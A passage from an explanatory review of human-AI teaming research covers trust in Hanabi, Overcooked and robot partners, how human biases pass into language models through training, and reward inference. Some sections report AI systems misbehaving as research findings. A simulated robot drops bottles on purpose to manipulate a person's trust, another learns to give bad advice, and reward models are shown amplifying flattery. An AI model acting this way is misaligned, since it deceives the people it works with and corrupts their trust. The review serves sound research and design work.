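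Starting with the bottles made people more willing to rely on the robot. Among 201 people who watched videos of it online, interventions fell by 54 per cent for the can and 31 per cent for the glass. Among 20 people who worked with a real robot, they fell by 100 and 71 per cent. A survey alone would have missed this improvement, because average stated trust did not differ significantly between the two versions. The researchers suggest that early successes raise trust more than later ones, so a robot that began with the glass gained a lot of trust from the people who let it try.

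### Liking and scores in Hanabi

People's opinions of a partner can also differ from the results they get with it. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) compared two partners for the card game. SmartBot followed rules written by a programmer, including common human conventions. Other-Play was trained by reinforcement learning, with a method meant to stop it from developing private conventions. Each of 29 people played three games with each partner without knowing which was which.

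People's scores with SmartBot and Other-Play did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred SmartBot. When they compared the two agents directly at the end, they also said that they trusted SmartBot more, understood it better and found it more reliable. Three people scored 24 out of 25 in a game with Other-Play, and two of them scored about twice as many points in total with it as with SmartBot, but all three still strongly preferred SmartBot. One participant complained about giving Other-Play a hint: "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

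The result for trust depends on how the question is asked. After each game, people also rated the statement "I do not trust the agent", and those ratings did not differ significantly between the partners. A direct comparison may reveal a difference that separate ratings are too coarse to show. Novices rated the partners similarly on most questions, while experienced players were much more negative about Other-Play. The researchers suggest that experienced players rely on recognising familiar situations, which they can't do with a partner whose moves make no sense to them.

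In *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) tested eight agents with 241 people. Each person played with two of the agents and rated their teamwork on measures including trust and predictability. Excluding an agent that played at random, the correlation between a team's score and its agent's rating was only 0.20, so differences in score accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in ratings.

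This larger study also weakens the idea that people dislike learned agents. Participants gave some of their highest ratings to agents trained by off-belief learning, which uses no human games. They rated SmartBot and Other-Play similarly, unlike the volunteers in the 2021 study. One possible reason for the difference is that the 2021 volunteers were mostly experienced players, the group that had disliked Other-Play.

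Obvious mistakes seemed to lower people's opinions of the agents. Participants could press a button whenever their partner made a questionable move. In 43 per cent of the cases where they pressed it after the agent played a card, the information the agent had showed that the card was unplayable. Agents also got lower ratings if they more often discarded cards that their information showed were playable. Apart from the random agent, none made this mistake in more than 0.5 per cent of its turns, but a rate of 0.5 per cent was associated with a rating about 4.5 points lower on a 35-point scale.

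Neither study included an agent that imitated people. In 2025, Siu and colleagues wanted to include such agents, among them the one Hu and colleagues had tested with Hanabi experts, but the agents' creators had not released them.

*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) came closer to varying human-likeness. In the study, 94 students played Hanabi with another person, with an agent whose rules came from human play, and with an agent that had learned by playing with the rule-based one. The researchers expected students to rate the human partner as the most cooperative and the learned agent as the least, because rules derived from human play would be easier to follow. The questionnaires did distinguish between partners of different quality. But agents trained with a single partner usually play worse with anyone else, so the learned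 agent probably differed from the rule-based one in skill as well as in human-likeness. Before filling in the questionnaires, the students also found out whether their partner was a person.

None of these experiments ran a clean test, which would give people two equally skilled partners, only one of which acted like a person, and measure all four kinds of trust. Strouse and colleagues' *Overcooked* study offers a hint, since people preferred an agent trained with a human clone to one that delivered about as many soups. But the preferred agent had practised with an imitation of people and was not itself an imitation.

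### Trust in a partner that adapts

An agent can earn higher trust ratings without learning from people. In *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) built an agent called TALENTS for a harder version of *Overcooked*, with two recipes and orders that expire. They trained a network on games between artificial agents, used it to sort styles of play into types, and trained TALENTS to cooperate with each type.

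During a game, TALENTS keeps a weight for each type, which represents how well that type explains its partner's behaviour. After every action, it multiplies each weight by a factor that is larger if the type made the action likely, and rescales the weights to add up to one. It then shares some of the weight among all K types:

new weight = (1 − α) × old weight + α / K

Suppose there are two types, choppers and servers, and each does its usual job 80 per cent of the time and the other job 20 per cent. If α = 0.1 and the weights are multiplied by those probabilities, the weight on "chopper" levels off at about 93 per cent as Ana keeps chopping. If she then switches to serving, TALENTS starts treating her as a server after two actions. Without the sharing step, ten chopping actions would make the odds about a million to one, and it would take more than ten serving actions to reverse them.

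The researchers recruited 119 people online, who played a four-minute round with each of three agents. Teams scored significantly more with TALENTS than with either a GAMMA agent or an ordinary best response to a group of artificial partners. People also rated TALENTS higher than the best response for trust (p = .04) and for how smoothly the team worked (p = .02). Its advantage over GAMMA on these two ratings was not significant. Judging by the reported statistics, only about 60 people's trust ratings were usable after the researchers removed careless answers.

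The longer paper on the same study, *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), mentions one human-like feature of the agents, their speed. People take three or four actions in the time an agent could take ten, so the researchers slowed all three agents down to human speed. Since the agents shared this feature, it can't explain why people trusted one more than another. People may have rated TALENTS as they did because it adapted to its partner or simply because it helped the team score more, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

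### Expecting human caution without copying it

A robot can also use a model of human biases to predict what its partner will do while avoiding those biases itself. *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) tested this with a robot arm that helped people stack cups. A stable tower always earned 20 points, while an unstable one earned 105 if it stood but collapsed 80 per cent of the time, for an average of 21.

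Many robots use a *noisily rational* model of people, which gives each action a probability that grows with its average reward:

P(a) ∝ exp(θ × average reward of a)

θ sets how consistently the person picks the better action. For any value of θ, this model can never make the stable tower the more likely choice, because 20 is less than 21. But people built the stable tower in 75 per cent of trials with the real robot.

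Prospect theory can explain this choice. With the exponent of 0.88 from Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, 105 points feel about 4.3 times as good as 20, so a one-in-five chance of 105 is less attractive than a certain 20, provided the person judges the odds correctly. Kwon and colleagues fitted the theory's curves to people's choices and gave the resulting model to the robot. In an earlier survey of 30 people, they had found that such a model was better at predicting drivers who stopped at a yellow light even when it was very unlikely to turn red. When stopping was the better choice, the two models predicted equally well.

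Ten people then built towers with the arm. When the arm used the noisily rational model, it often reached for the cup the person wanted. When it used prospect theory, it got in the way less, and the pair finished significantly sooner. People also felt that the work went more efficiently with this version, but their preference for it was just short of statistically significant (p < .07). With only ten people, six of whom had used the robot before, this is weak evidence about preference, and the study did not measure trust.

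The robot took its partner's caution into account when planning but was not cautious itself, and the experiment provides no evidence that sharing that caution would have made it a better partner.

### From human-like to predictable to trusted

Copying human conventions probably makes an agent easier to predict, but copying the noise in human behaviour makes it harder. The usual argument for human-like agents, that people can predict them more easily and therefore trust them more, is thus only partly right about prediction. People found SmartBot easier to understand than Other-Play, and SmartBot's human conventions are a likely reason. But a robot that always turns the heat down when the rice boils over is less like the cooks than one that samples from their choices, and Ana could predict it much more easily.

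People may also fail to recognise behaviour like their own. In a driving simulator study, *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), many participants struggled to tell automated driving styles apart and misidentified the one that matched their own. Participants rated the matching style lower than a passive style that adapted to oncoming traffic, which most of them preferred. The researchers conclude that drivers may want a car to drive the way they believe they drive. *Designing The Drive* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people rated their comfort at 4.6 with standard automated driving and 5 with a personalised version, but the difference was not significant.

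Some evidence supports the second half of the argument, that predictability leads to trust. The survey *Dave...I can assure you...that it's going to be all right* (2017) describes a game in which people risked coins by entrusting them to another player. They risked more with an opponent they knew was a program than with one they believed was human, which was really a program with some human-like quirks. The experimenters suggested that people expected the machine to be more consistent. If so, expected consistency increased trust here and apparent humanity reduced it, though the quirks themselves may have put people off.

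Predictability is not enough for trust. Ana can predict that Ben will undersalt the soup, so she adds the salt herself. Siu and colleagues define trust, following John Lee and Katrina See, as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. A predictable agent that doesn't help can't earn this kind of trust. Varied behaviour doesn't necessarily reduce trust. In the 2025 Hanabi study, agents that used a wider mix of moves tended to get better ratings (a correlation of 0.30), perhaps because a good player has to do different things in different situations. Siu and colleagues point out that people might want a much more repetitive partner for factory work.

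### Human-likeness and misplaced trust

Even if acting like a person increases trust, the extra trust may be a mistake. If the robot moves around the kitchen as Ben does, Ana may assume that it knows what Ben knows and fails only where he would fail. But a robot trained to copy Ben can do badly in situations unlike those on the film, and Ana's experience of Ben would not help her predict those failures.

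Suppose the robot carries wine glasses safely 98 per cent of the time on a dry floor but only 40 per cent of the time on a wet one, and the floor is wet one evening in twenty. Its overall success rate is 95 per cent, above the 75 per cent needed to make relying on it worthwhile. But on a wet floor, letting it carry a glass loses an average of 4.2 points. Ana could trust the robot the right amount on average and still trust it too much on those evenings. Siu and colleagues use the term *trust resolution* for how well the situations in which someone trusts a system match those it can handle.

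The evidence that people may trust human-like agents too much comes mostly from agents that look or sound human, and much less from agents trained to act like people. *How Voice and Helpfulness Shape Perceptions in Human-Agent Teams* (2023) reports a 2016 finding by de Visser and colleagues that people may lose less trust in a human-like agent after a mistake than in a more machine-like one. An unhelpful agent could therefore do more harm if it seemed human, because people would keep relying on it. A review, *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), found that people tended to report more trust in agents that looked more human, but did not always trust those agents' advice more during a task. In those cases, the danger of misplaced trust is smaller than surveys suggest.

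Making an agent seem human may not increase trust much if people don't reliably trust other people more than they trust machines. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (2025), which pooled earlier experiments, found no significant difference between human and artificial partners in either stated trust or trusting behaviour. For stated trust, the data were too ambiguous to rule out a difference.

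One reply to the objection is that people learn from failures. In Chen and colleagues' data, trust fell when the robot dropped something, and it fell furthest among people who had trusted it most. But the first failure may be the one that breaks a glass, and de Visser's result suggests that people would be slower to adjust their trust in a robot that seemed human.

Designers can choose human-like signals that carry accurate information. Maehigashi, Tsumura and Yamada (2022), in *Experimental Investigation of Trust in Anthropomorphic Agents as Task Partners*, found that trust in a human-shaped robot generally fell between trust in an AI program and trust in a person. They suggest that designers could adjust human-like features to match people's trust to what a machine can do. Pauses could work similarly. Hu and colleagues made their Hanabi agents wait longer when several moves looked about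 equally good, partly to hide which players were agents. Such pauses also reflect how difficult the choice is for the agent. If a robot only copied the timing of Ben's pauses, Ana would learn what Ben finds difficult, which may be quite different from what the robot finds difficult.

Training a robot to maximise trust would make the problem worse. Chen and colleagues simulated a robot that dropped the wine glass nine times in ten and could also fail on purpose. A version trained to maximise the team's points first tried to pick up the can. If the simulated person let it, the robot inferred that trust was high and deliberately dropped the bottles so that the person would take the glass. This version averaged −1.36 points, compared with −1.65 for a version trained to maximise trust.

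Rewarding only the team's results has its own risks. In *ToP-ToM* (Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi, 2023), a robot advised a simulated teammate in a card game about when to accuse an opponent of cheating. The teammate tended to do the opposite when its trust was low, so the robot learned to give bad advice. The researchers warn that a real person who discovered this would stop trusting the robot, and they added trust to its reward to discourage this behaviour. Dropping bottles on purpose has the same problem, since it misleads Ana about how well the robot handles them. Chen and colleagues' robot arm couldn't speak, but a household robot that can speak could instead tell Ana that it often drops wine glasses.

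## How human biases reach trained systems

A robot that undersalts the soup may have learned the habit from Ben, or its scale may be faulty. To show that Ben was the source, the designers would have to change what the robot learned from him, keep everything else the same and check whether the error changed. Researchers can do this with a small network, but it is much harder with a large language model, which usually learns from text first, then from example answers, then from people's judgements of its own answers. The finished system may also change how people behave, and their new behaviour may become training data for the next system.

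### How a small bias can grow in training

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people groups of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the groups were more sad, but people gave that answer 53 per cent of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on people's answers, and it classified 65 per cent of new groups as more sad. When they trained the same network on the correct answers, almost all of the bias disappeared, so the bias must have come from the people.

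The network had also made the bias much larger. To find out why, the researchers trained it on two more sets of answers. The table gives each bias as the percentage points by which "more sad" answers exceeded 50 per cent.

| Answers used for training | Accuracy of those answers | Their bias | The network's bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| Correct answers with a few switched to "more sad" | 97% | 3 | 3 |
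| People's answers | 63% | 3 | 15 |
| Random answers, slightly more of them "more sad" | 50% | 3 | 50 |

A bias of 50 means that the network answered "more sad" every time. If the answers it learns from are random, the faces don't help predict them, so the network's best guess is always the more common answer. People's answers were partly random, so their slight lean towards "more sad" decided the network's answer in many of the harder cases. Similarly, a robot that always takes the most likely action turns a 70 per cent habit into a 100 per cent one.

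The network trained on people's answers was right 66 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the people, but it had five times their bias. Like Goldberg's formulas, it removed noise from people's judgements, but this also exposed a bias that the noise had partly hidden.

### Text and choices used in pretraining

An agent trained on recorded choices can inherit habits just as directly, as Maia probably did with its preference for captures and checks. For text, some of the clearest evidence comes from *word embeddings*, lists of numbers that a program assigns to words based on which other words appear near them. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026) cites research in which embeddings learned from huge collections of text reproduced people's implicit associations about social groups. The program learns only from patterns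 in the text, without example answers or human judges, so the associations almost certainly came from the text.

It is harder to show that text is the source of an error in decision-making. The direct test would be to train two identical models, one on ordinary text and the other on text without the error. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, considered pretraining the same model on different collections of text but rejected this as too expensive. Researchers have instead compared models at different stages of training, which can show when a bias appeared but not always why.

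### Demonstrations used in fine-tuning

Developers usually make a language model follow instructions by fine-tuning it on examples of instructions and good answers, which is called *instruction tuning*. People wrote many of the examples, and their biases may have affected the answers.

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, looked for several human biases before and after this stage. One was the *certainty effect*, which appears when people choose between gambles like these:

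- a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 or a 25 per cent chance of $3,000
- an 80 per cent chance of $4,000 or $3,000 for certain

The second choice is the first with both probabilities multiplied by four. Under expected utility theory, anyone who chooses the $4,000 option in the first should choose it in the second, but many people switch to the certain $3,000. The researchers' bias score is the share of certain prizes a model chooses in the second kind of question minus the share of equivalent risky prizes it chooses in the first. If these shares are 90 and 70 per cent, the score is 0.2. A score of zero means certainty makes no difference, and a negative score means the model's choices shift in the opposite direction from people's.

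They also tested *belief bias*, the tendency to judge an argument's logic by whether its conclusion sounds true. The score in the table measures how much more often a model correctly rejected an invalid argument when its conclusion was implausible than when the argument used made-up words.

| Model | Training | Certainty effect | Belief bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Text only | 0.00 | 0.04 |
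| GPT-3 | With instruction tuning | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| GPT-3 | With human feedback as well | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| T5 | Text only | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| T5 | With instruction tuning | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| Mistral | Text only | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Mistral | With instruction tuning | 0.29 | 0.31 |

Every score rose after instruction tuning, although the increase in T5's certainty effect was not statistically significant. Results were mixed for a third bias, the *decoy effect*, in which adding a clearly worse product makes a similar but better one more attractive.

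These results suggest that the examples introduced the biases, but the models may already have had them. A model that hasn't learned to answer questions may not respond to their content enough to show a bias. In the decoy test, the original GPT-3 chose the last option almost every time, whatever it was. The researchers gave the text-only models a few sample questions about arbitrary choices, such as between a white shirt and a black one. Mistral's certainty effect then rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as after instruction tuning. The samples taught it the format but nothing about certain prizes, so Mistral's bias probably came from pretraining. The other text-only models' scores stayed low.

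In the 2025 study, Itzhak and colleagues separated the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning by fine-tuning two pretrained models, OLMo and T5, on the same two sets of examples. One set was mostly conversations, and the other covered more than a thousand language tasks. They fine-tuned each model on each set three times, with different random starting points, and measured 32 biases. If biases come from the fine-tuning examples, models that share examples should have similar biases, whichever pretrained model they started from.

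The pretrained model affected bias more than the fine-tuning examples did. On average, bias scores were 12 per cent further apart between models with different pretrained models than between models that shared one. Using different fine-tuning examples rather than identical ones widened the gap by only 4 per cent. On the certainty effect, the original instruction tuning had pushed OLMo in the opposite direction from people and T5 in the same direction as people. Most versions of each model kept that direction after the examples were swapped. The same overall pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned.

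However, the grouping was weak. The silhouette score, which is near 1 when groups are clearly separate and near 0 when they overlap, was 0.104 when the researchers grouped models by pretraining and 0.028 when they grouped them by fine-tuning examples. The researchers also fine-tuned with small adapters, which may have limited the effect of the examples. OLMo and T5 differ in size and design as well as in the text they learned from. The experiment is therefore good evidence that many differences between models arise before fine-tuning, but weaker evidence that human errors in the text cause them.

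### Judgements used as reward

Developers also train models on people's judgements. Judges commonly compare two answers, and a *reward model* learns to give each answer a score, r, so that the probability of a judge preferring answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

Suppose Ana's neighbours help to train the robot's conversation. Seventy per cent prefer to hear that their burnt omelette is delicious, and the others want the truth. Flattery then scores ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85 higher than honesty. If the robot starts by giving each answer half the time, the odds of flattery after training under the anchored rule are exp(0.85 / λ). Although only 70 per cent of the neighbours prefer flattery, the robot flatters people 84 per cent of the time at λ = 0.5 and over 99.9 per cent at λ = 0.1.

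*Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* describes a 2026 study in which Cheng and colleagues found that flattering answers can increase people's trust in an AI system and their preference for it. The same answers can make people less willing to take responsibility or make up after a quarrel. People who judge answers might therefore reward ones that harm them, even if they wouldn't flatter anyone themselves.

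*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, lists training on biased people's judgements as one of the root causes of cognitive biases in language models. GPT-3's certainty effect rose from 0.24 to 0.67 after human feedback, which fits this explanation. But OpenAI did not publish exact training details, so the two versions may have differed in other ways. The score also depended on the test format, falling to 0.43 when the researchers included one sample question.

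To show that a model's certainty effect came from its human judges, researchers would have to measure the effect in the judges, then train some copies of the model on judgements from people who show it strongly and other copies on judgements from people who show it weakly. If the copies differed in the same way as the judges, that would be strong evidence that the models inherited the effect. *Instructed to Bias* did not run this experiment.

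Training on human judgements can also hide a bias without removing it. Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite research on models that described African Americans positively when asked about them directly. When dialect was the only clue to a speaker's race, the same models were more likely to assign lower-status jobs to speakers of African American English than to speakers of Standard American English who had said the same thing. Training on human preferences had reduced the open bias but apparently not the hidden one. Designers can try to correct biased judgements only if they know which biases to look for.

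### When people know they are training a machine

People may choose differently when they know what their recorded choices will be used for, yet designers often treat these records as a sample of normal behaviour. Treiman, Ho and Kool tested this with the *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and neither gets anything if the other rejects the offer. People often reject offers they consider unfair, although someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero.

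In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), participants accepted or rejected 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. Some knew that their responses would train an AI system to play the game. In the first experiment, with 213 people, those training the system rejected more offers of $3 or less than the others (p = .01). They expected to play against it later, so they might have been protecting their own future earnings. In the second experiment, with 335 people, some participants knew that only other people would face the system. They rejected unfair offers about as often as those who expected to face it themselves, and both groups rejected more than people who weren't training anything (p < .001).

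In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) reported the same change in behaviour across five experiments. They also invited participants to play again and told them that no AI system would learn from this second session. Those who had trained a system the first time continued to behave differently, so even records from the second session would not show how they had originally played.

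Suppose Ana usually eats leftovers on Mondays, but throws them away when the robot is watching because she wants it to cook fresh food. A clone trained on the evenings it watched would predict her other Mondays badly. But the same records could be more useful than records of her normal behaviour for choosing her dinner. The robot can't tell from the records whether they show what she normally does or what she wants it to learn.

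It isn't clear why people changed their behaviour. According to WashU's account of the research, *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024), Kool cautioned that the researchers had not asked participants for their reasons. The experiment may simply have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. Participants in the 2023 experiments also had only a few cents at stake.

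A later study, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), tested how carefully people think about what they are teaching. Participants trained a system to respond to offers. Accepting low offers would have earned them more immediately and taught the system to accept low offers in future, including those the participants made. They still rejected unfair offers, and the researchers concluded that they relied more on intuition than calculation. The system learns that intuition from the data, whether it is an error or a principle worth paying for.

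### Feedback loops

A trained system can also change people who aren't trying to teach it anything. Glickman and Sharot showed their biased network's answers to new participants. Each person first judged a group of faces alone, then saw the network's answer and could change their own. The researchers focused mainly on the first judgement, because people couldn't have copied it from the network.

At the start, the new participants called about half the groups more sad, which was the correct proportion. By the last block of trials with the network, this had risen to 61 per cent. Other versions of the experiment used answers from other people instead of the network, or used false labels. Each version had 50 participants.

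| Source of the answers | What participants believed | "More sad" in the last block |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Network | 61% |
| Network | Another person | 55% |
| Other people | Network | 55% |
| Other people | Other people | No reliable change from the start |

The network's answers had more influence than people's, partly because they were more biased and partly because participants thought a machine had produced them. Participants changed their answer 33 per cent of the time when the network disagreed with them, compared with 11 per cent when they knew the other answer came from a person.

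Working with an accurate algorithm can also reduce human errors. In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. After they worked with an algorithm that was always correct, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points raised their own estimates by about 2 points. The two algorithms had equally large effects on a common scale, but people thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

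The researchers found a similar effect with Stable Diffusion, an image generator. When they asked it for pictures of a financial manager, 85 per cent of the pictures showed white men. After seeing some of these pictures, people more often picked a white man when asked which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. People who saw abstract patterns instead showed no such change.

These experiments cover one pass through a feedback loop, from people to a machine and back to people. The researchers did not train a second network on the answers of people influenced by the first, so they could not tell whether the bias would keep growing. Marin-Llobet and colleagues argue that biases do compound from one generation of models to the next. But they also describe hiring experiments in which people followed a moderately biased model's racial preferences almost exactly and resisted only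 when the bias was extreme. If people behave this way elsewhere, the bias might grow more slowly once it becomes obvious, though it could do a great deal of harm before then. A direct test would compare a model trained on people's choices from before they used a biased system with one trained on their choices from afterwards.

### Human-like errors in software decisions

A model can make the same error as people without having learned it from them. Sovrano, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Is General-Purpose AI Reasoning Sensitive to Data-Induced Cognitive Biases?*, faced this problem when they tested models for eight biases in software engineering. They began with 16 dilemmas, each in two versions, that asked which of two options an engineer should choose. The versions differed only in wording that might trigger a bias, such as a remark that a method had worked before. Language models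 then generated more pairs, about 300 for each bias. The researchers translated every pair into a logic program to check that both versions had the same correct answer and needed the same number of reasoning steps.

*Sensitivity* is the share of pairs in which a model gave different answers to the two versions. Across six inexpensive models from the GPT, Llama and DeepSeek families, average sensitivity ranged from 5.9 per cent for anchoring (relying too much on the first piece of information) to 35.3 per cent for hindsight bias (judging a past decision by how it turned out). Sensitivity reached 49 per cent on the more complex tasks.

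The effect of complexity varied by bias. The table compares the dilemmas needing the most reasoning steps with those needing the fewest.

| Bias | Change in sensitivity, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Confirmation | +34 |
| Framing | +23 |
| Availability | +10 |
| Bandwagon | +9 |
| Anchoring | +4 |
| Overconfidence | No significant change |
| Hindsight | −17 |
| Hyperbolic discounting (preferring small, early rewards) | −18 |

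The scores also depended heavily on which model wrote the dilemmas. Sensitivity to framing, for example, was 39 per cent on one model's dilemmas and 5 per cent on another's. The figures are therefore better evidence that these biases exist than of how often they would affect real decisions.

Sovrano and colleagues say it is unclear whether the models had copied human biases from their training data or were using shortcuts because of limited computation. Greater sensitivity on harder problems fits either explanation. People rely more on shortcuts when problems get harder, and a model could have copied that pattern, but it might also use shortcuts because it can't follow a long argument reliably. *CogBias* (2026), another benchmark, uses "bias" to mean only that a model's behaviour resembles people's, because the underlying processes differ.

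In a follow-up, *Mitigating Prompt-Induced Cognitive Biases in General-Purpose AI for Software Engineering*, Sovrano, Dominici and Bacchelli (2026) prompted the same kinds of inexpensive models to avoid cognitive biases or to reason step by step. Neither instruction significantly reduced sensitivity to any individual bias. But when the models first wrote out relevant rules of good software engineering and those rules were included in the prompt, overall sensitivity fell by about half. The models could evidently state many of the rules but didn't always apply them. This fits the shortcut explanation slightly better, although the models could still have learned the shortcuts from people.

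### Biases that fade, reverse or have no human source

Newer models should still show human biases if models simply absorb them. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested seven models from about 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on management decisions. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the model moved in the same direction as people.

| Bias | Average score |
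|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.16 |
| Availability | −0.04 |
| Escalation of commitment (persisting with a failing plan) | −0.07 |
| Confirmation | −0.14 |
| Framing | −0.34 |
| Loss aversion | −0.59 |

Only anchoring clearly resembled the human bias. Asking someone whether dinner will take more than 74 minutes might pull their next estimate towards 74, and a similar question had this kind of effect on all seven models. Framing reliably had the opposite effect from the one it has on people, moving the average answer by more than three steps on an 11-option scale. The other scores were less certain because the study had only five questions for each bias, and results varied widely across the loss aversion questions.

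Letting the models reason for longer did not reliably reduce any of the biases. Asking them to repeat the numbers in a question before answering slightly lowered the anchoring score on all five questions, but the result was just short of statistical significance (p = .057).

Kraishan suggests that training models to sound rational may have made them overcorrect. A model that chooses only by average winnings would show something like the reversed loss aversion in the table. This explanation is a hypothesis, but the results fit Binz and colleagues' finding that post-training makes models worse at predicting people. The results also show that a model can become less human-like and still be biased.

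Other biases may have no human source. Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite evidence that language models favour text written by language models, and that they rate their own writing above other models' even when people judge it to be equally good. In other research, models choosing between equally good candidates from invented social groups came to favour some groups over others, although no human prejudice about these groups could have existed.

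An agent can develop such a bias from its own experience. Suppose two brands of rice each turn out well 80 per cent of the time. The robot tries each once, then always buys the brand with the better average. There is a 32 per cent chance (2 × 0.8 × 0.2) that one succeeds and the other fails. The robot then never buys the brand that failed again, because that brand's average stays at zero and the other's can never fall that low. It therefore never collects the evidence that would correct its mistake.

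Studies disagree about whether post-training strengthens or weakens human biases, and both findings may be right, partly because they come from different generations of models. In 2023, instruction tuning taught models to answer questions, which made hidden tendencies visible. Later training put more emphasis on correct answers, which can remove some human errors but may leave others unchanged. *Instructed to Bias* contains an early sign of this. Compared with the last version of GPT-3 in the study, GPT-4 had a weaker certainty effect (0.20 against 0.43) and slightly weaker belief bias, but one form of the decoy effect rose from 0.00 to 0.38. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that training on mathematics and logic may have reduced the belief bias, while the decoy questions had no correct answer for training to reward.

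That can't be the whole explanation, because Kraishan's anchoring and framing questions were both about management decisions, yet one bias persisted and the other reversed. Researchers would need to test the same model after every stage of its training to find out what happened to each bias. Marin-Llobet and colleagues have asked AI companies to give outside researchers access to those intermediate versions.

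## Separating what people want from the mistakes they make

Suppose the designers have shown that the robot learned from Ben to undersalt the soup. They still don't know whether to correct it, because Ben may be misjudging the salt or may like mild soup. A robot that only has to predict Ben can ignore this question, since he adds 7 grams either way, but one that cooks for him has to know what he was aiming for. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Christiano describes this difficulty as finding a better policy than the one the machine is learning from.

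### Choices as evidence of goals

*Reward inference*, or inverse reinforcement learning, treats people's choices as evidence of what they want. The robot considers many possible rewards and favours those that would have made the observed choices likely. To do this, it needs a model of how people choose, which Ho and Griffiths call a forward model, as part of the inverse model that infers rewards from choices.

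The usual choice is the *Boltzmann model*, the noisily rational model that failed to predict people's caution in the cup-stacking experiment. If option A is worth r_A to someone and option B is worth r_B, the model gives the probability of choosing A as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r_A − r_B)))

The number β represents how consistently the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they pick the better option almost every time.

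Suppose Ana chooses risotto over stew 80 per cent of the time. Running the formula backwards gives

β(r_A − r_B) = ln(0.8 / 0.2) ≈ 1.39

At β = 1, risotto is worth about 1.39 units more to her than stew. The difference is 0.69 at β = 2 and 2.77 at β = 0.5. Her choices reveal only the product of β and this difference, but risotto is worth more to her at any positive β.

Now suppose the robot always mentions risotto first, and Ana leans towards whatever she hears first by 2 units, for reasons unrelated to the food. At β = 1,

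(r_A − r_B) + 2 ≈ 1.39

so r_A − r_B ≈ −0.61, and stew is worth about 0.61 units more. The same choices support opposite conclusions about what Ana wants. Watching a thousand more dinners would measure the 80 per cent more precisely without showing which conclusion is right.

The robot could try mentioning stew first. If Ana has no lean towards the dish mentioned first, she should still choose risotto 80 per cent of the time, but if she leans by 2 units, that should fall to about 7 per cent. This experiment could show that the order affects her choices, but not that it is irrelevant to what she wants, because she might enjoy taking the robot's first suggestion. Most people would call the effect a bias, but that judgement doesn't come from the data.

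### How consistent to assume people are

Even if Ana has no bias, the robot can misjudge what she wants by assuming that she chooses more carefully than she does. Suppose it believes that one of the two dishes is worth 1 unit more to her but has no idea which, and she then picks stew once. The robot becomes 73 per cent confident that she prefers stew if it assumes β = 1, and 99 per cent confident if it assumes β = 5. But if her real β is 1 and she prefers risotto, she will still pick stew 27 per cent of the time, and a robot that assumes β = 5 will then be almost certain of the wrong answer.

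In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) found in simulations and a study with people that overestimating rationality can badly damage reward inference. They recommend estimating the rationality level, β, from data separately for each kind of feedback. Showing a robot how to do a task can be much harder than saying which of two attempts was better, so people's demonstrations may contain more errors than their comparisons.

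Estimating β this way helped even when people had systematic biases that the Boltzmann model doesn't include. A lower β makes the robot draw weaker conclusions from each choice, so biased choices mislead it less. But no positive β could reverse its conclusion about risotto and stew, because the robot needs a model of the bias to do that.

### Why behaviour alone can't reveal the goal

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that this problem is general. They model a person as a reward and a *planner*, which turns the reward into actions, including mistaken ones. Any planner and reward that together produce the person's behaviour are a possible explanation of it. They also assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't help.

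Even with this knowledge, the observer can make any reward fit the behaviour by pairing it with a suitable planner. The table gives some explanations of Ben's soup.

| What Ben wants | How he acts on it |
|---|---|
| Soup with 10 grams of salt | Sensibly, except that he misjudges the amount |
| Soup with 7 grams of salt | Without error |
| To do exactly what he does | Without error |
| Nothing at all | By fixed habit |
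| The worst soup possible | By always doing the opposite of what would achieve it |

A robot that believed the last explanation would try to ruin Ben's dinner. Armstrong and Mindermann also use an earlier worst-case result to show that, whatever the robot does, some reward consistent with the person's behaviour would make its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

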